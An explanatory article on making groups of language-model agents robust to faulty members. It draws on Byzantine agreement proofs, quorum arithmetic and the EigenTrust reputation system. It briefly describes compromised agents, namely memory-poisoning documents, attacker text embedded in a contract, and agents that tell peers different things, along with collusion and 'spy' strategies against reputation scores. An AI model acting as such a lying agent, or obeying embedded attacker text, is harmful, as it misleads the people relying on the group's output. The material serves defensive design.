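# What Byzantine fault tolerance and peer-to-peer reputation systems teach about faulty language-model agents

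## What it means for a language-model agent to be faulty

A language-model agent is a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, run in a loop. Software feeds the model instructions and messages, and the model produces text. That text may trigger a tool, such as a web search or a file reader, whose output goes back to the model for the next step. Developers increasingly run several agents together to split up a long job or check one another's work. The agents communicate mostly in ordinary prose, and much of it consists of claims, such as that a function returns a list or that a contract runs until 2031. Some of these claims are false, because an agent made a mistake or an attacker has gained control of it. Two older branches of computer science, Byzantine fault tolerance and peer-to-peer reputation systems, dealt with groups in which some members gave wrong answers or lied,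 and researchers now borrow from both.

### How claims travel in a group

The layout of a group of agents determines which of them read a claim. *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a common arrangement in which a coordinator sends the same problem to every agent, collects their answers and reasoning, and sends the collection back to them for another attempt until a stopping condition is met, usually majority agreement. In other groups, which have no coordinator, agents read one another's answers and revise their own over several rounds, a procedure known as debate. In a chain, each agent's output becomes the next one's input. For example, one agent extracts clauses and passes its notes to another that writes the summary. Whether extra agents help depends heavily on the task. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues,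 2025) compared groups with single agents and found relative gains of up to 80.8% on financial analysis, but losses of up to 70.0% on a planning task whose steps had to be done in order.

For example, seven agents might receive the same 200-page services contract and have to report the annual fee. The body of the contract gives $3.6 million, but an amendment near the end raises the fee to $4.2 million, which is the correct answer. Some of the agents report $3.6 million.

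Extracting the annual value from a contract is harder than it sounds. In *A Few Good Clauses* (2026), five frontier models attempted this on a test set of 24 contracts and scored between 0.25 and 0.48 on F1, a measure that runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both wrong and missed values. The same models scored 0.79 or better when extracting the contract's name. The test set is small and stronger models have appeared since, so the gap between the two fields is more informative than the scores.

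Once one agent has reported the wrong fee, others may take it up. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, planted a single false claim in groups of agents and tracked how many came to repeat it or to rely on it as a premise. By the end of the runs the average share was 100% in groups with a central hub, 92% in layered chains and 98% in groups where the agents wrote to one another directly. They also fitted a simple model of the spread. Each message from an agent that holds the claim leads its reader to adopt it with probability β, and in each round an agent that holds the claim drops it with probability δ. While few agents hold the claim, it gains ground whenever

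βρ > δ,

where ρ is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix that records who reads whom, and so rises with the density of connections. If all seven contract readers read one another's messages, ρ is 6. The fitted values for groups without a hub were β = 0.37 and δ = 0.025, which puts about 2.2 on the left against 0.025 on the right. Those values belong to Xie and colleagues' own tasks, and agents that can reopen the contract would presumably drop a false fee more often. They would have to drop it very much more often to reverse the inequality.

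### Silence, honest error and hostile behaviour

An agent may stop and send no more messages, which the older literature calls a crash fault. This can happen because a server fails or a connection drops. Ruan and colleagues add a cause peculiar to language models, in which an agent keeps reasoning indefinitely. This is the mildest fault because the other agents can set a deadline and carry on without the missing member.

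Partial omissions are harder to notice. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) dropped, delayed and damaged messages between agents, then examined the runs that failed. Among failures with complete records, 20.7% gave no immediate sign of a problem, but the share was 76.2% where part of a message's content was missing. For example, "$3.6 million, until the amendment" can arrive as "$3.6 million", which looks like a complete message.

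An agent can also make an honest error. Suppose it reads the body of the contract but overlooks the amendment, then sends everyone the wrong figure, $3.6 million, on time and in the required format. He and Yu (2026), in *The Honest Quorum Problem*, call this an epistemic fault, meaning a wrong judgment from a member that has followed every rule of the protocol. In this field, an "honest" agent is one that follows the protocol, even if its judgment is wrong.

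The remaining kind is the Byzantine fault, in which a member behaves arbitrarily. It may lie, and it may tell different members different things. Language-model agents can start to behave this way without any change to the model itself. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes crafted documents that corrupt an agent's memory when the agent retrieves them, and compromised agents that exploit their peers' trust. In the contract job, the contract itself could contain the attacker's text.

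| Fault | Does the agent follow the protocol? | In the contract example | What the other agents observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence (crash fault) | Until it stops | It never sends a figure | A missed deadline |
| Honest error | Yes | It misses the amendment and sends $3.6 million to all six peers | Nothing unusual |
| Arbitrary or hostile behaviour (Byzantine fault) | Not necessarily | It sends $3.6 million to three peers and $4.2 million to three | Nothing unusual, unless they compare messages |

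Writers disagree about where to draw the line between the last two rows, and their choice can determine whether a group has too many faulty members. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) applies "Byzantine" both to agents that break the protocol and to agents that follow it but produce unreliable answers. Its experiments also used groups of seven, with four strong agents, two weak ones and one adversary. Three of the seven are Byzantine under that definition, but only one is under He and Yu's, which covers only agents outside the protocol-compliant set. Classical protocols for ordinary unsigned messages need more than two-thirds of the members to be sound, so a group of seven can tolerate at most two faulty members. This group therefore exceeds the limit under the broader definition and stays within it under He and Yu's. The narrower definition is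 more helpful because agents that read poorly need different remedies from agents that lie.

### Honest is not the same as correct

The distinction between honest and correct hardly arose in the older work. *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Castro and Liskov, 1999) defines a machine as non-faulty if it follows the algorithm and no attacker can forge its signature. It also requires every machine to be deterministic and to start in the same state, so all machines that follow the algorithm compute the same correct result when they receive the same requests in the same order. A user can therefore accept a result after receiving f + 1 matching replies, where f is the largest number of faulty machines the protocol can tolerate. At most f of those replies come from faulty machines, so at least one comes from a non-faulty machine, and the result they share must be correct.

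Under the same rule, with f = 2, three matching replies from the seven contract readers still guarantee that at least one honest agent reported the figure. They no longer guarantee that the figure is right, since that agent may have missed the amendment. The protocol's rules cover format, signatures, deadlines, sending everyone the same message and similar matters. The protocol has no way to check whether an agent has properly carried out an instruction like "Read the contract and report the annual fee", and an agent that read the wrong page has not broken any of its rules.

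*The Byzantine Generals Problem*, the 1982 paper by Lamport, Shostak and Pease that gave the field its name, acknowledges this limit. It describes generals who must agree on a plan although some of them are traitors. A few traitors must not be able to make the loyal generals adopt a bad plan, but the paper says that "bad plan" is hard to formalise and does not try to define it. It also says that when a faulty sensor feeds several processors, a solution can ensure that they all use the same input value, but that value may be meaningless.

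### Agreement, validity and termination

A group decision should have three properties. Agreement means that all honest agents end with the same value, here the same annual fee. Validity determines which agreed values are acceptable. A standard version accepts only a value that some honest agent proposed, which stops hostile agents from imposing an invented number on the group. Termination means that the group reaches a decision, and researchers call a failure to do so a loss of liveness.

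A group can agree on a false figure. He and Yu prove this with a construction that closely fits the contract job. Suppose that no agent is hostile and that the quorum, the number of agents who must sign a figure for the group to accept it, is five of the seven. Five agents miss the amendment and sign $3.6 million once each, and the other two abstain. The quorum forms, every honest agent accepts the result, and the procedure ends. Agreement and termination both hold, but the fee is wrong by $600,000 a year.

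The standard validity rule does not exclude $3.6 million, because an honest agent proposed it. A stricter rule, external validity, requires the agreed value to pass a check that every member can run. One obvious check is whether the figure appears in the contract, but $3.6 million does. A check that excluded it would have to establish which fee is in force, which is the task the agents were originally given.

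No method of counting votes can avoid this problem. He and Yu describe two situations in which the members, signatures and votes are identical, but the accepted value is right in one and wrong in the other. A rule based only on the votes must treat both the same way. To guarantee a correct result, a group needs something beyond the votes, such as a reliable checker, independent evidence, or a limit on how many honest members will endorse the same false value.

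A case much like the contract one has turned up in company filings. *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* (2026) concerns four language-model systems that searched US companies' annual reports for covenant thresholds, the financial limits that a borrower promises its lenders to respect. Its companion study, *From Prompt to Variable* (2026), describes a sample of 220 filings in which all four systems had recorded no threshold. Other language models read the full filings and found a threshold in 16 of them, though they may have missed others. The estimated share of all such filings with a missed threshold is about 5%, or about 1% on a narrower definition of a threshold. All 16 misses came from rules that the four systems shared, such as the rule that selected which passages they would see. A vote among the four could not have caught any of these misses, because all four had given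 the same answer.

Termination can fail even when no agent is hostile. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) gave each agent in a group a random starting number and had the group settle on one of those numbers. Only 41.6% of the 600 runs without Byzantine agents ended in valid agreement. Across the study, most failures were groups running out of time or stalling rather than settling on a bad number. Both models were small, and the larger succeeded in 67.4% of runs against 15.8% for the smaller, so the overall rate is a poor guide to today's best models.

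Stopping too soon is also risky. In an example from Ruan and colleagues, three agents answer a mathematics problem with 17, 17 and 13, and the correct answer is 13. A coordinator that stops at the first majority returns 17. If it instead lets the agents read each other's reasoning, the majority changes to 13 a round later.

### What the older fields offer

Byzantine fault tolerance came out of a NASA-funded project to make computers reliable enough to fly commercial aircraft, which Wensley, Goldberg and colleagues describe in *SIFT*. It is meant to let a group of machines behave like one dependable machine while some of them fail in arbitrary ways. Castro and Liskov later made it fast enough for ordinary networked services exposed to attacks and software errors.

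Reputation systems, by contrast, were meant to help strangers on the internet decide whom to deal with, by collecting and publishing evidence of past conduct. File-sharing networks adopted the idea to combat fake files. *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, by Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, describes one such system, which scores each member on its history of uploads.

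There are three main views on how to apply these methods to language-model agents. One is to run the classical rules in ordinary code, which counts the votes and discards outlying values, while the models only supply the figures. Another is to rely on the agents' ability to judge content. An agent that receives "$3.6 million" with a page reference can look for a later amendment and reject the figure, however many of its peers support it. The third is to weight agents by their record, so that an agent that misread the last ten contracts has little influence on the eleventh.

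The views differ on two questions. The first is how correlated the agents' errors are, meaning how often they fall on the same questions. If all seven agents run on the same model and receive the contract through the same text-splitting tool, five of them may miss the amendment for the same reason, and tolerating two faulty members offers no protection. The second is whether a group can vote on the claims. Two agents that report an annual fee either give the same number or do not. But if one reports that the supplier may end the contract when payment is late, and another that it may do so after a written warning and thirty days, the first claim is not simply true or false, and it is unclear whether the two should count as votes for the same answer.

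## Where the one-third limit on faulty nodes comes from

A group needs at least seven members to tolerate two faulty ones. Engineers ran into this limit while designing SIFT, an aircraft computer whose processors had to agree on the time, sensor readings and diagnostic test results. Pease, Shostak and Lamport (1980), in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, recall that the project at first "naively assumed" simple majority votes would be enough. According to Lamport's later note on the paper, most people then believed that three processors could tolerate a fault in one of them. They can if the faulty processor gives the other two the same wrong reading, but agreement can fail if it gives them different readings.

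In the problem Pease and colleagues set, every member starts with a private value, such as its own sensor reading. The members exchange messages, and each honest member then writes down a list with one entry per member. All honest members must end with the same list, and the entry for each honest member must be the value it really holds. A liar's entry can be anything, as long as every honest member records the same thing. The honest members can then apply the same rule to their lists, such as taking a majority or a median, and get the same answer.

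Lamport and colleagues simplified the problem by treating one sender at a time. A commander sends a value to the other members, the lieutenants. All honest lieutenants must use the same value, and if the commander is honest, it must be the value the commander sent. Running the procedure once with each member as commander fills in the whole list. Messages arrive intact, the receiver knows who sent each one, and members notice when a message is missing. But a member can lie about what another member told it.

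### Why three members cannot survive one liar

Suppose agent A reports the contract's annual fee to agents B and C, who then tell each other what they heard. One of the three may be lying. The table shows three possible cases.

| Liar | A tells B | A tells C | C tells B | B tells C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | $4.2 million | $4.2 million | "A said $3.6 million" | "A said $4.2 million" |
| A | $4.2 million | $3.6 million | "A said $3.6 million" | "A said $4.2 million" |
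| B | $3.6 million | $3.6 million | "A said $3.6 million" | "A said $4.2 million" |

B receives the same messages whether A or C is lying. If C is lying, A is honest and B must use A's figure of $4.2 million. Since B cannot tell the two cases apart, it must also use $4.2 million when A is lying. By the same reasoning, C cannot tell whether A or B is lying, so it must use the figure it received from A, $3.6 million, in both cases. So when A lies, B and C end up with different fees even though both are honest.

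Further rounds of messages do not help, because the liar can keep lying consistently. Lamport and colleagues warn readers to distrust informal arguments like this one, because they have seen equally plausible "proofs" of false results. The 1980 paper by Pease and colleagues gives a rigorous proof. It constructs complete message histories for the three cases and shows that no procedure works, even with infinitely many rounds.

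The result for three members extends to larger groups. Suppose a method worked for six agents even if two of them lied. Three machines could then run two agents each. If one machine lied, at most two of the six agents would lie, so the method would still work, and the three machines would have tolerated one liar. That is impossible, so no such method for six agents exists. The same reasoning rules out a method for any group of 3f or fewer members, where f is the number of liars the group has to tolerate.

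### Four members and one liar, message by message

Adding one more honest member solves the problem. Suppose agent A is the commander of agents B, C and D, and D is the liar. In the first round, A sends the figure $4.2 million to the other three. In the second round, B and C each report that figure truthfully to the other two recipients, but D tells B that it heard $3.6 million and tells C that it heard $5 million. B now has $4.2 million from both A and C and $3.6 million from D, so it takes the majority value, $4.2 million. C has $4.2 million from both A and B and $5 million from D, so it reaches the same figure.

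Now let A be the liar. It sends $4.2 million to B but $3.6 million to C and D. The three lieutenants are honest and pass on what they heard, so each has one report of $4.2 million and two of $3.6 million. They all record $3.6 million as A's value. If A had sent three different figures, there would be no majority, and each lieutenant would record a default value fixed in advance.

In this second case the lieutenants have agreed on the wrong fee, which the conditions allow because A is dishonest. B, C and D then each take a turn as commander. If those three read the contract correctly, everyone's list has $3.6 million for A and $4.2 million for each of the others, so the majority value is correct.

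With more liars, a member passing on a report may also tell different listeners different things. Lamport and colleagues handle this by recursion, with each lieutenant passing on its value by acting as commander in a smaller run of the same procedure that tolerates f − 1 liars. If the original commander is a liar, at most f − 1 liars remain among the n − 1 lieutenants, so the smaller runs work and all honest lieutenants end up with the same reports. If the commander is honest, the honest lieutenants outnumber the lying ones, so the majority value is the commander's.

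The number of messages grows quickly. Four members need nine messages to settle one member's value. Seven members guarding against two liars need 156 (6 + 30 + 120), or 1,092 to settle all seven values, although they can bundle many of these together. The procedure also takes f + 1 rounds, and Dolev and Strong proved that signing the messages does not reduce that number.

### The arithmetic of quorums

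Many later protocols count votes instead of relaying reports. A member accepts a value once it has matching votes from a quorum, and the protocol must prevent two quorums from accepting different values.

Let q be the size of the quorum. It cannot be larger than n − f, because the f faulty members may never vote and the group would wait forever. Two quorums of size q drawn from n members share at least 2q − n of them. If that overlap contains at least f + 1 members, at least one is honest, and an honest member votes for only one value. Both quorums must then have accepted the same value. Putting the largest possible quorum, q = n − f, into the overlap condition gives

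2(n − f) − n ≥ f + 1, which simplifies to n ≥ 3f + 1.

With n = 3f + 1 members, a quorum has 2f + 1 members, and any two quorums share at least f + 1. Pease and colleagues use the same overlap in their 1980 proof, with sets of more than (n + f)/2 members.

With seven contract readers, up to two of which may lie, the quorum is five votes. If $3.6 million and $4.2 million each got five votes, at least three agents must have voted for both. At least one of those three would be honest, and the protocol forbids honest agents from voting twice, so the two figures can't both reach a quorum. With six agents, the quorum could be only four, because the two liars might not vote. Two sets of four may have only the liars in common, so both figures could reach a quorum.

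### How the limit moves with the assumptions

In the three-agent example, an authenticated channel, such as a private line between each pair of agents, lets B know which messages come from A. But B cannot prove to C what A said unless A signs its messages. Only A can produce A's digital signature, and anyone can check it. If A signs both $4.2 million and $3.6 million, B and C can swap the signed messages and see that A lied. If A signed only $4.2 million, C has no signed message to back up a false report. Three agents are therefore enough when they sign their messages.

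The word "authenticated" causes confusion here because papers use it in two senses. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) uses it for channels and gives the limit as 3f + 1. *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony* (Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer, 1988) uses "authenticated Byzantine" for faulty members in a system with signatures, where a group can tolerate any number of faults if messages arrive on time.

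Dolev and Strong's 1983 protocol achieves this, and the research blog Decentralized Thoughts (2019) explains how. A member that accepts a value adds its signature and sends the value on. In round k, a member accepts a value only if it carries k different signatures, starting with the commander's. Suppose there is one liar and there are two rounds. A lying commander could say nothing in the first round, then send a signed value to B alone in the second, too late for B to tell the others. B rejects this value because it has one signature instead of two. In general, the protocol runs for f + 1 rounds, so a value accepted in the last round has f + 1 signatures. At least one belongs to an honest member, who has already sent the value to everyone.

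This protocol only ensures that everyone hears the same thing from one commander. If the group then takes a majority of its members' own values, the honest members still have to outnumber the liars, so the group needs at least 2f + 1 members. *Synchronous Byzantine Agreement with Expected O(1) Rounds, Expected O(n^2) Communication* describes a randomised protocol that works at this limit. It needs ten rounds on average, however large the group, if the attacker chooses in advance which members to corrupt.

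Signatures have limits even when messages arrive on time. Dolev and Strong's rule depends on the round in which a message arrived, and a member cannot prove that round to a client who was offline. Decentralized Thoughts notes that the protocol does not work for such clients once half or more of the members are faulty. *On the Composition of Authenticated Byzantine Agreement* proves that no protocol tolerating a third or more faulty members stays secure when even two runs sharing one set-up of keys overlap. Agents working on several contracts in parallel could easily be in that position.

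Late messages remove the advantage of signatures. Dwork and colleagues study partial synchrony, in which a limit on delays exists but nobody knows it, or a known limit applies only after some unknown moment. Consider six agents, two of them liars, with long delays between two honest pairs. One pair has read $4.2 million and the other $3.6 million, and the liars tell each pair that they agree with it. Each pair hears the same figure from four agents, counting its own members, and nothing from the other two. Those two might have crashed, so the pair cannot wait for them indefinitely, and the two pairs settle on different fees. The liars can sign both figures with their own keys, and the honest agents discover the conflict only after they have settled. Tolerating f faulty agents therefore takes at least 3f + 1 agents in total, with or without signatures. Protocols for this setting never let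 honest members disagree, however long the delays, but they guarantee a decision only once messages start arriving on time.

If message delays have no limit, a member cannot tell whether another member has crashed or is only slow. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson (1985), in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process*, proved that no deterministic protocol can then guarantee a decision if even one member might crash. They show that from some starting position the group could still decide either way, and that an unlucky order of message deliveries can keep both outcomes open forever. Protocols that make random choices can escape this result because they need to reach a decision only with probability 1.

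A trusted coordinator makes the problem much easier. If every agent reports its figure to one reliable program, no agent can tell different members different things. If at most f of 2f + 1 agents are faulty, at least f + 1 are honest. As long as the honest agents all report the same figure, the program can accept the first figure reported by f + 1 agents, without setting a deadline. Five agents can therefore tolerate two liars. But the group has no protection if the coordinator fails or an attacker takes it over.

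Most of the limits in the table below come from Dwork and colleagues. The 2f + 1 limit for a trusted coordinator follows from the count just given.

| Faults and safeguards | Message delays | Smallest group that survives f faults | With f = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members crash | Known limit | No minimum beyond f | No minimum beyond 2 |
| Members crash | Partial synchrony | 2f + 1 | 5 |
| Members lie, without signatures | Known limit or partial synchrony | 3f + 1 | 7 |
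| Members lie, with signatures, and the group passes on one commander's value | Known limit | No minimum beyond f | No minimum beyond 2 |
| Members lie, with signatures, and the group takes a majority of its own values | Known limit | 2f + 1 | 5 |
| Members lie, with signatures | Partial synchrony | 3f + 1 | 7 |
| Members crash, deterministic protocol | No limit | Impossible, even for f = 1 | Impossible |
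| Members lie to a trusted coordinator that counts votes | No limit needed if honest reports eventually arrive | 2f + 1 | 5 |

### Agreeing approximately

For some quantities, such as a temperature, it is enough for the honest members' final values to be close. Dolev, Lynch and three colleagues introduced this problem, called approximate agreement, in 1985. *Asynchronous Approximate Agreement with Quadratic Communication* (2024) gives the two conditions. The honest members' final values must lie within a chosen distance ε of one another, and each must lie between the lowest and highest of their starting values.

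Dolev and colleagues' method uses a trimming filter. In each round, every member sends its value to all the others, sorts the values it has, discards the f highest and the f lowest, and averages the rest. Suppose three honest members hold 10, 12 and 14, and a faulty fourth member sends 1000 to one of them and −1000 to another. The member that received 1000 discards it and 10, then averages 12 and 14 to get 13. The member that received −1000 discards it and 14, then averages 10 and 12 to get 11. Without the filter, their averages would have been 259 and −241.

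The third honest member's average also falls between 11 and 13, whatever the liar sends it, so the range of honest values has shrunk from 4 to 2. *Byzantine Agreement with Unknown Participants and Failures* (2021) proves for a closely related rule that the new values lie between the midpoint of the lowest and median honest values and the midpoint of the median and highest. In this group of four, the range at least halves every round, so nine rounds are enough to bring the honest members' values within 0.01 of one another.

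The filter works without identifying the faulty node. *Iterative Approximate Byzantine Consensus in Arbitrary Directed Graphs – Part II* (2012) explains that a false value left after trimming must fall between two honest values, so it cannot pull the average outside the honest range.

Approximate agreement still needs 3f + 1 members when there are no signatures. If two honest members hold 10 and 14, a liar can send each its own number back. The first then has 10, 10 and 14, drops the highest and lowest, and keeps 10. The second has 10, 14 and 14 and keeps 14, so the two never get closer. Lamport and colleagues prove that no other rule would do better, because an approximate method for three generals could be turned into an exact one, which is impossible. The commander would name one o'clock to order an attack and two o'clock to order a retreat. Even if the lieutenants' times differed by ten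 minutes, they could tell which order was meant, asking each other one question in unclear cases.

Approximate agreement does get around Fischer, Lynch and Paterson's result. A deterministic protocol can reach approximate agreement with no limit on delays, as long as fewer than a third of the members are faulty.

The filter works poorly for the contract job. If five honest agents report $3.6 million and two report the correct $4.2 million, a filter set for two faults discards both correct figures because they are the highest. If the group were split more evenly, the filter might return $3.9 million, a figure that isn't in the contract.

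### When members cannot all talk to one another

So far, every member could message every other directly. In a sparser network, some messages have to pass through other members, who may be liars. Anand and Pappas give the classical condition for unsigned messages: the group needs at least 3f + 1 members, and the network must stay connected if any 2f or fewer of them are removed. Any two members that are not directly linked then have at least 2f + 1 separate routes between them, and liars can block or corrupt at most f of these. With signed messages, Lamport and colleagues require only that the honest members be connected to one another through honest members.

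These conditions are not enough for the trimming filter, which looks only at values from immediate neighbours. For example, suppose eight honest agents are split into two teams of four, and each agent can talk to its teammates and to one partner on the other team. One team starts with the value 10 and the other with 20, and the filter is set to tolerate one fault. Each agent on the first team has four 10s, including its own, and one 20 from its partner. It discards the 20 as the highest value and stays at 10. The other team stays at 20 for the same reason. The teams never agree, although every agent is honest and splitting the network would require removing four of them.

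*Iterative Approximate Byzantine Consensus in Arbitrary Directed Graphs* (2012) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for this kind of averaging. For any choice of f or fewer possibly faulty members, and any two separate, non-empty sets of the remaining members, at least one of the two sets must contain a member that hears from f + 1 or more non-faulty members outside its own set. The two teams of four fail this test because each agent hears from only one agent on the other team. Checking the condition requires going through every possible division of the network, and Anand and Pappas did this by computer for their network.

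Lee and colleagues use a similar condition, called (f + 1)-robustness, to design networks of language-model agents. They let f be the number of faulty neighbours any one agent may have, instead of the number in the whole group. Robust networks can have fewer links than a fully connected group, which saves time and money because the agents read fewer messages.

### What the theorems take as given

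All these results assume that at most f members are faulty. If f is 2 and three of the seven members lie, the guarantees no longer apply. The mathematics doesn't show that the limit holds for a particular group. For language-model agents, whether that limit holds depends largely on whether they fail together.

The theorems also assume a fixed list of members whose identities nobody can fake. Suppose a group of seven includes two liars, and the person controlling them enrols three more agents. The group now has ten members, five of them liars, which is well past the one-third limit even though every new member has its own name and keys.

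Honest members must also follow the algorithm exactly. The 3f + 1 theorem shows that a suitable algorithm exists, but agents told in a prompt to "reach consensus" may not follow one. Anand and Pappas found that such agents often failed to agree, even in groups large enough to meet the 3f + 1 requirement.

The guarantee also depends on the validity rule. Dwork and colleagues use strong unanimity, under which members that all start with the same value must decide on that value, even if some of them are faulty. Weak unanimity requires this only when no member is faulty. Approximate agreement requires the result to lie within the range of the honest members' starting values. All three rules compare the result only with the members' starting values.

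Under external validity, the group may decide on a value v only if P(v) is true, where P is a test that returns true or false. A faulty member's proposal is acceptable if it passes the test. Every honest member must get the same result from P for the same value, or one may accept a proposal that another rejects.

Even a reliable test can give a weaker guarantee when the group averages its values. *Validated Byzantine Asynchronous Multidimensional Approximate Agreement* (2022) guarantees that, for lists of numbers, the result lies in the convex hull of the values that pass. For single numbers, this is the range between the lowest and highest passing values. If $3.6 million and $4.2 million both pass, the group may settle on $3.9 million. The theorems can ensure that a group agrees on a value, but that value will be true only if the validity rule excludes false values.

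## How file-sharing networks scored their members and how the scores were cheated

The agreement theorems need a fixed list of members, and the file-sharing networks of the early 2000s had no such list. Anyone could join Gnutella, one of the best known, under an invented name. Each user's program, called a peer, sent searches to its neighbours, which passed them on to theirs, and any peer that received a search could offer a file in reply. Many of these files were fake. Some carried viruses, but far more were decoys, damaged or mislabelled files that attackers offered in reply to almost any search. Copyright owners planted some of the decoys, according to the technology-policy blog Freedom to Tinker. *Choosing Reputable Servents in a P2P Network* (2002) traced the problem to anonymity and proposed that peers keep and share records of one another's conduct.

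On the auction site eBay, buyers and sellers rated each other, and a central server added up the last six months of ratings. A network with no central server had to collect ratings some other way. According to Kamvar and colleagues, earlier designs either consulted only a few peers, which gave a narrow view, or asked everyone at every search, which clogged the network. Their system, EigenTrust (2003), gives each peer one score based on the experience of the whole network. It scores peers instead of files because an attacker can produce an unlimited number of fake files.

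### From ratings to scores

After each download, a peer records +1 if the file was good and −1 if it was fake or the transfer failed. Let s_ij be the sum of peer i's ratings of peer j. EigenTrust sets negative sums to zero and divides by the total, so that each peer's ratings of the others add up to 1:

c_ij = max(s_ij, 0) / Σ_k max(s_ik, 0).

Suppose peer B has received nine good files and one fake from A, two good files from M1, and five fakes from M2. The sums are 8, 2 and −5, and B's ratings become 0.8 for A, 0.2 for M1 and 0 for M2. Without this step, a liar could give an accomplice a rating of a million. But it also discards information. B gives M2 the same zero it gives a stranger, and a peer that has made only one successful download gives the source of that file a rating of 1, the maximum.

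A peer can learn about strangers by asking the peers it trusts and weighting each answer by that trust. It can then ask their acquaintances, and so on. If every peer keeps doing this, under mild conditions they all arrive at the same list of scores, t, which satisfies t = Cᵀt. C is the table of all the ratings c_ij, and multiplying by Cᵀ adds up the ratings each peer has received, weighted by the scores of the peers that gave them. Google's PageRank scores web pages in much the same way. A random walk through the network gives the same scores. The walk moves from each peer to one of the peers that peer rates, with probability equal to the rating, and a peer's score is the share of time the walk spends there.

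The weakness of this basic version is that a group of colluders can trap the walk by rating only one another. EigenTrust therefore relies on a few pre-trusted peers, such as the network's designers, and repeats the update

t ← (1 − a)Cᵀt + ap

until the scores stop changing. The list p divides a total of 1 among the pre-trusted peers and gives everyone else 0. The constant a, between 0 and 1, is the probability that the walk jumps back to a pre-trusted peer at any step. The list p also supplies the starting scores, and it stands in for the ratings of any peer that has no positive ratings to give.

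### Two colluders and one good rating

Suppose, as above, that A gives all its trust to B, and B gives 0.8 of its trust to A and 0.2 to M1. M1 and M2 are colluders who rate only each other. The table shows what happens with and without pre-trusted peers.

| | A | B | M1 | M2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pre-trusted peers, at the start | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| After 2 rounds | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
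| After 20 rounds | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| A pre-trusted, a = 0.2, final scores | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.12 |

Without pre-trusted peers, B passes a fifth of its score to M1 in every round, and none of it comes back. A and B therefore lose a fifth of their scores every two rounds, and the colluders eventually hold all of the score.

With A pre-trusted and a = 0.2, the final scores must satisfy four equations:

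A = 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8B  
B = 0.8A  
M1 = 0.8 × (0.2B + M2)  
M2 = 0.8M1

The first two give A = 0.2/0.488, or about 0.41, and B = 0.33. The other two then give M1 = 0.15 and M2 = 0.12. Together the colluders get about a quarter of the total, but both would have scored zero if B had never rated M1 above zero.

The colluders still gain by rating each other. If M1 rated nobody, EigenTrust would treat it as trusting A, and M1 would score only 0.07. Raising a reduces the damage, and with a = 0.5 the colluders' combined share falls to 0.06. But it also makes every score depend more on how close a peer is to A, which hurts honest peers that A's acquaintances have never dealt with. The method also fails if a pre-trusted peer is a colluder, so Kamvar and colleagues suggest choosing very few pre-trusted peers.

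### Keeping the scores without a server

To compute a peer's score, the network needs only the ratings given by peers that have downloaded from it and those peers' own scores. In Kamvar and colleagues' first distributed version, each peer collects these and computes its own score, so it could lie about the result. In the secure version, several other peers, called score managers, each compute the score. A hash function picks the managers by turning the peer's identifier into effectively random positions in the network, so a peer cannot choose who scores it. Anyone who needs the score asks all the managers and takes the majority answer.

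This brings back the voting problem, since some score managers may lie. Kamvar and colleagues estimate that a group of colluders making up more than 40% of the network could influence the scores, and they assume in their simulations that the managers compute the scores correctly. The computation is light, and in a simulated network of 1,000 peers the scores settled in fewer than ten rounds.

EigenTrust picks a download source at random, with probability proportional to the source's score. In a simulation with 20 honest peers, always choosing the highest-scoring source gave one peer an ever larger share of the traffic, and it was a different peer in each run. EigenTrust also reserves a 10% chance for peers with a score of zero, because newcomers would otherwise never be chosen and could not earn a score.

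### What happened when simulated peers attacked

Kamvar and colleagues tested EigenTrust in simulated networks with about 60 good peers, three of them pre-trusted, and varying numbers of malicious ones. The attackers linked to the best-connected peers and answered many searches. Good peers also sent a fake file by mistake 5% of the time, so no system could have eliminated fakes entirely.

Simple collusion achieved little against EigenTrust. When 40% of the peers were malicious, sent only fake files and rated one another highly, about 87% of downloads were fake without EigenTrust and about 10% with it. The colluders had no good ratings from outside the group, so little of the network's trust reached them.

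Malicious peers did better by sending some real files. In a network of 73 peers, the 20 malicious ones did the most damage when half the files they sent were real. In that case, 28% of all downloads were fake. But this strategy requires attackers to supply the real files they want to keep off the network.

The most efficient attack used two kinds of malicious peer. Spies sent only real files, earned good ratings, and gave all their trust to partners that sent only fakes. With about 500 real uploads, the attackers got other peers to download around 5,000 fakes, compared with about 2,500 for the same number of real uploads when every attacker mixed real files with fakes. The spies exploited EigenTrust's assumption that peers who send good files also give honest ratings.

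Donato, Paniccia and colleagues, in *New Metrics for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, found that spies did far more harm in their own simulations, which had 100 good peers and five pre-trusted ones. As a remedy, they proposed giving each peer two more scores. A peer's "badness" is the total of the negative ratings it receives, weighted by the raters' EigenTrust scores. Its "dishonesty" is the total badness of the peers it has vouched for. A spy therefore has no badness but high dishonesty. The table gives the share of downloads that were fake.

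| Malicious peers, including spies | Collusion without spies, EigenTrust | Collusion with spies, EigenTrust | Collusion with spies, badness and dishonesty added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4% | 10% | 3% |
| 10% | 6% | 23% | 3% |
| 25% | 7% | 39% | 3% |
| 50% | 10% | 56% | 2% |
| 70% | 15.5% | 60% | 2% |

The remedy penalises peers that vouch for bad ones, so it hardly helps against peers that send fakes but rate others truthfully. When these peers made up 70% of the network, the share of fake downloads fell only from 13% to 11%. The remedy can also wrongly penalise good peers, although Donato and colleagues kept these mistakes below 3% by tuning the thresholds.

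EigenTrust has no defense against a peer that answers one request in every hundred with a virus and the rest with good files, because that peer keeps an excellent score. Kamvar and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that the system suits networks that share music and films, where an occasional fake does little harm.

### A score for one member's record

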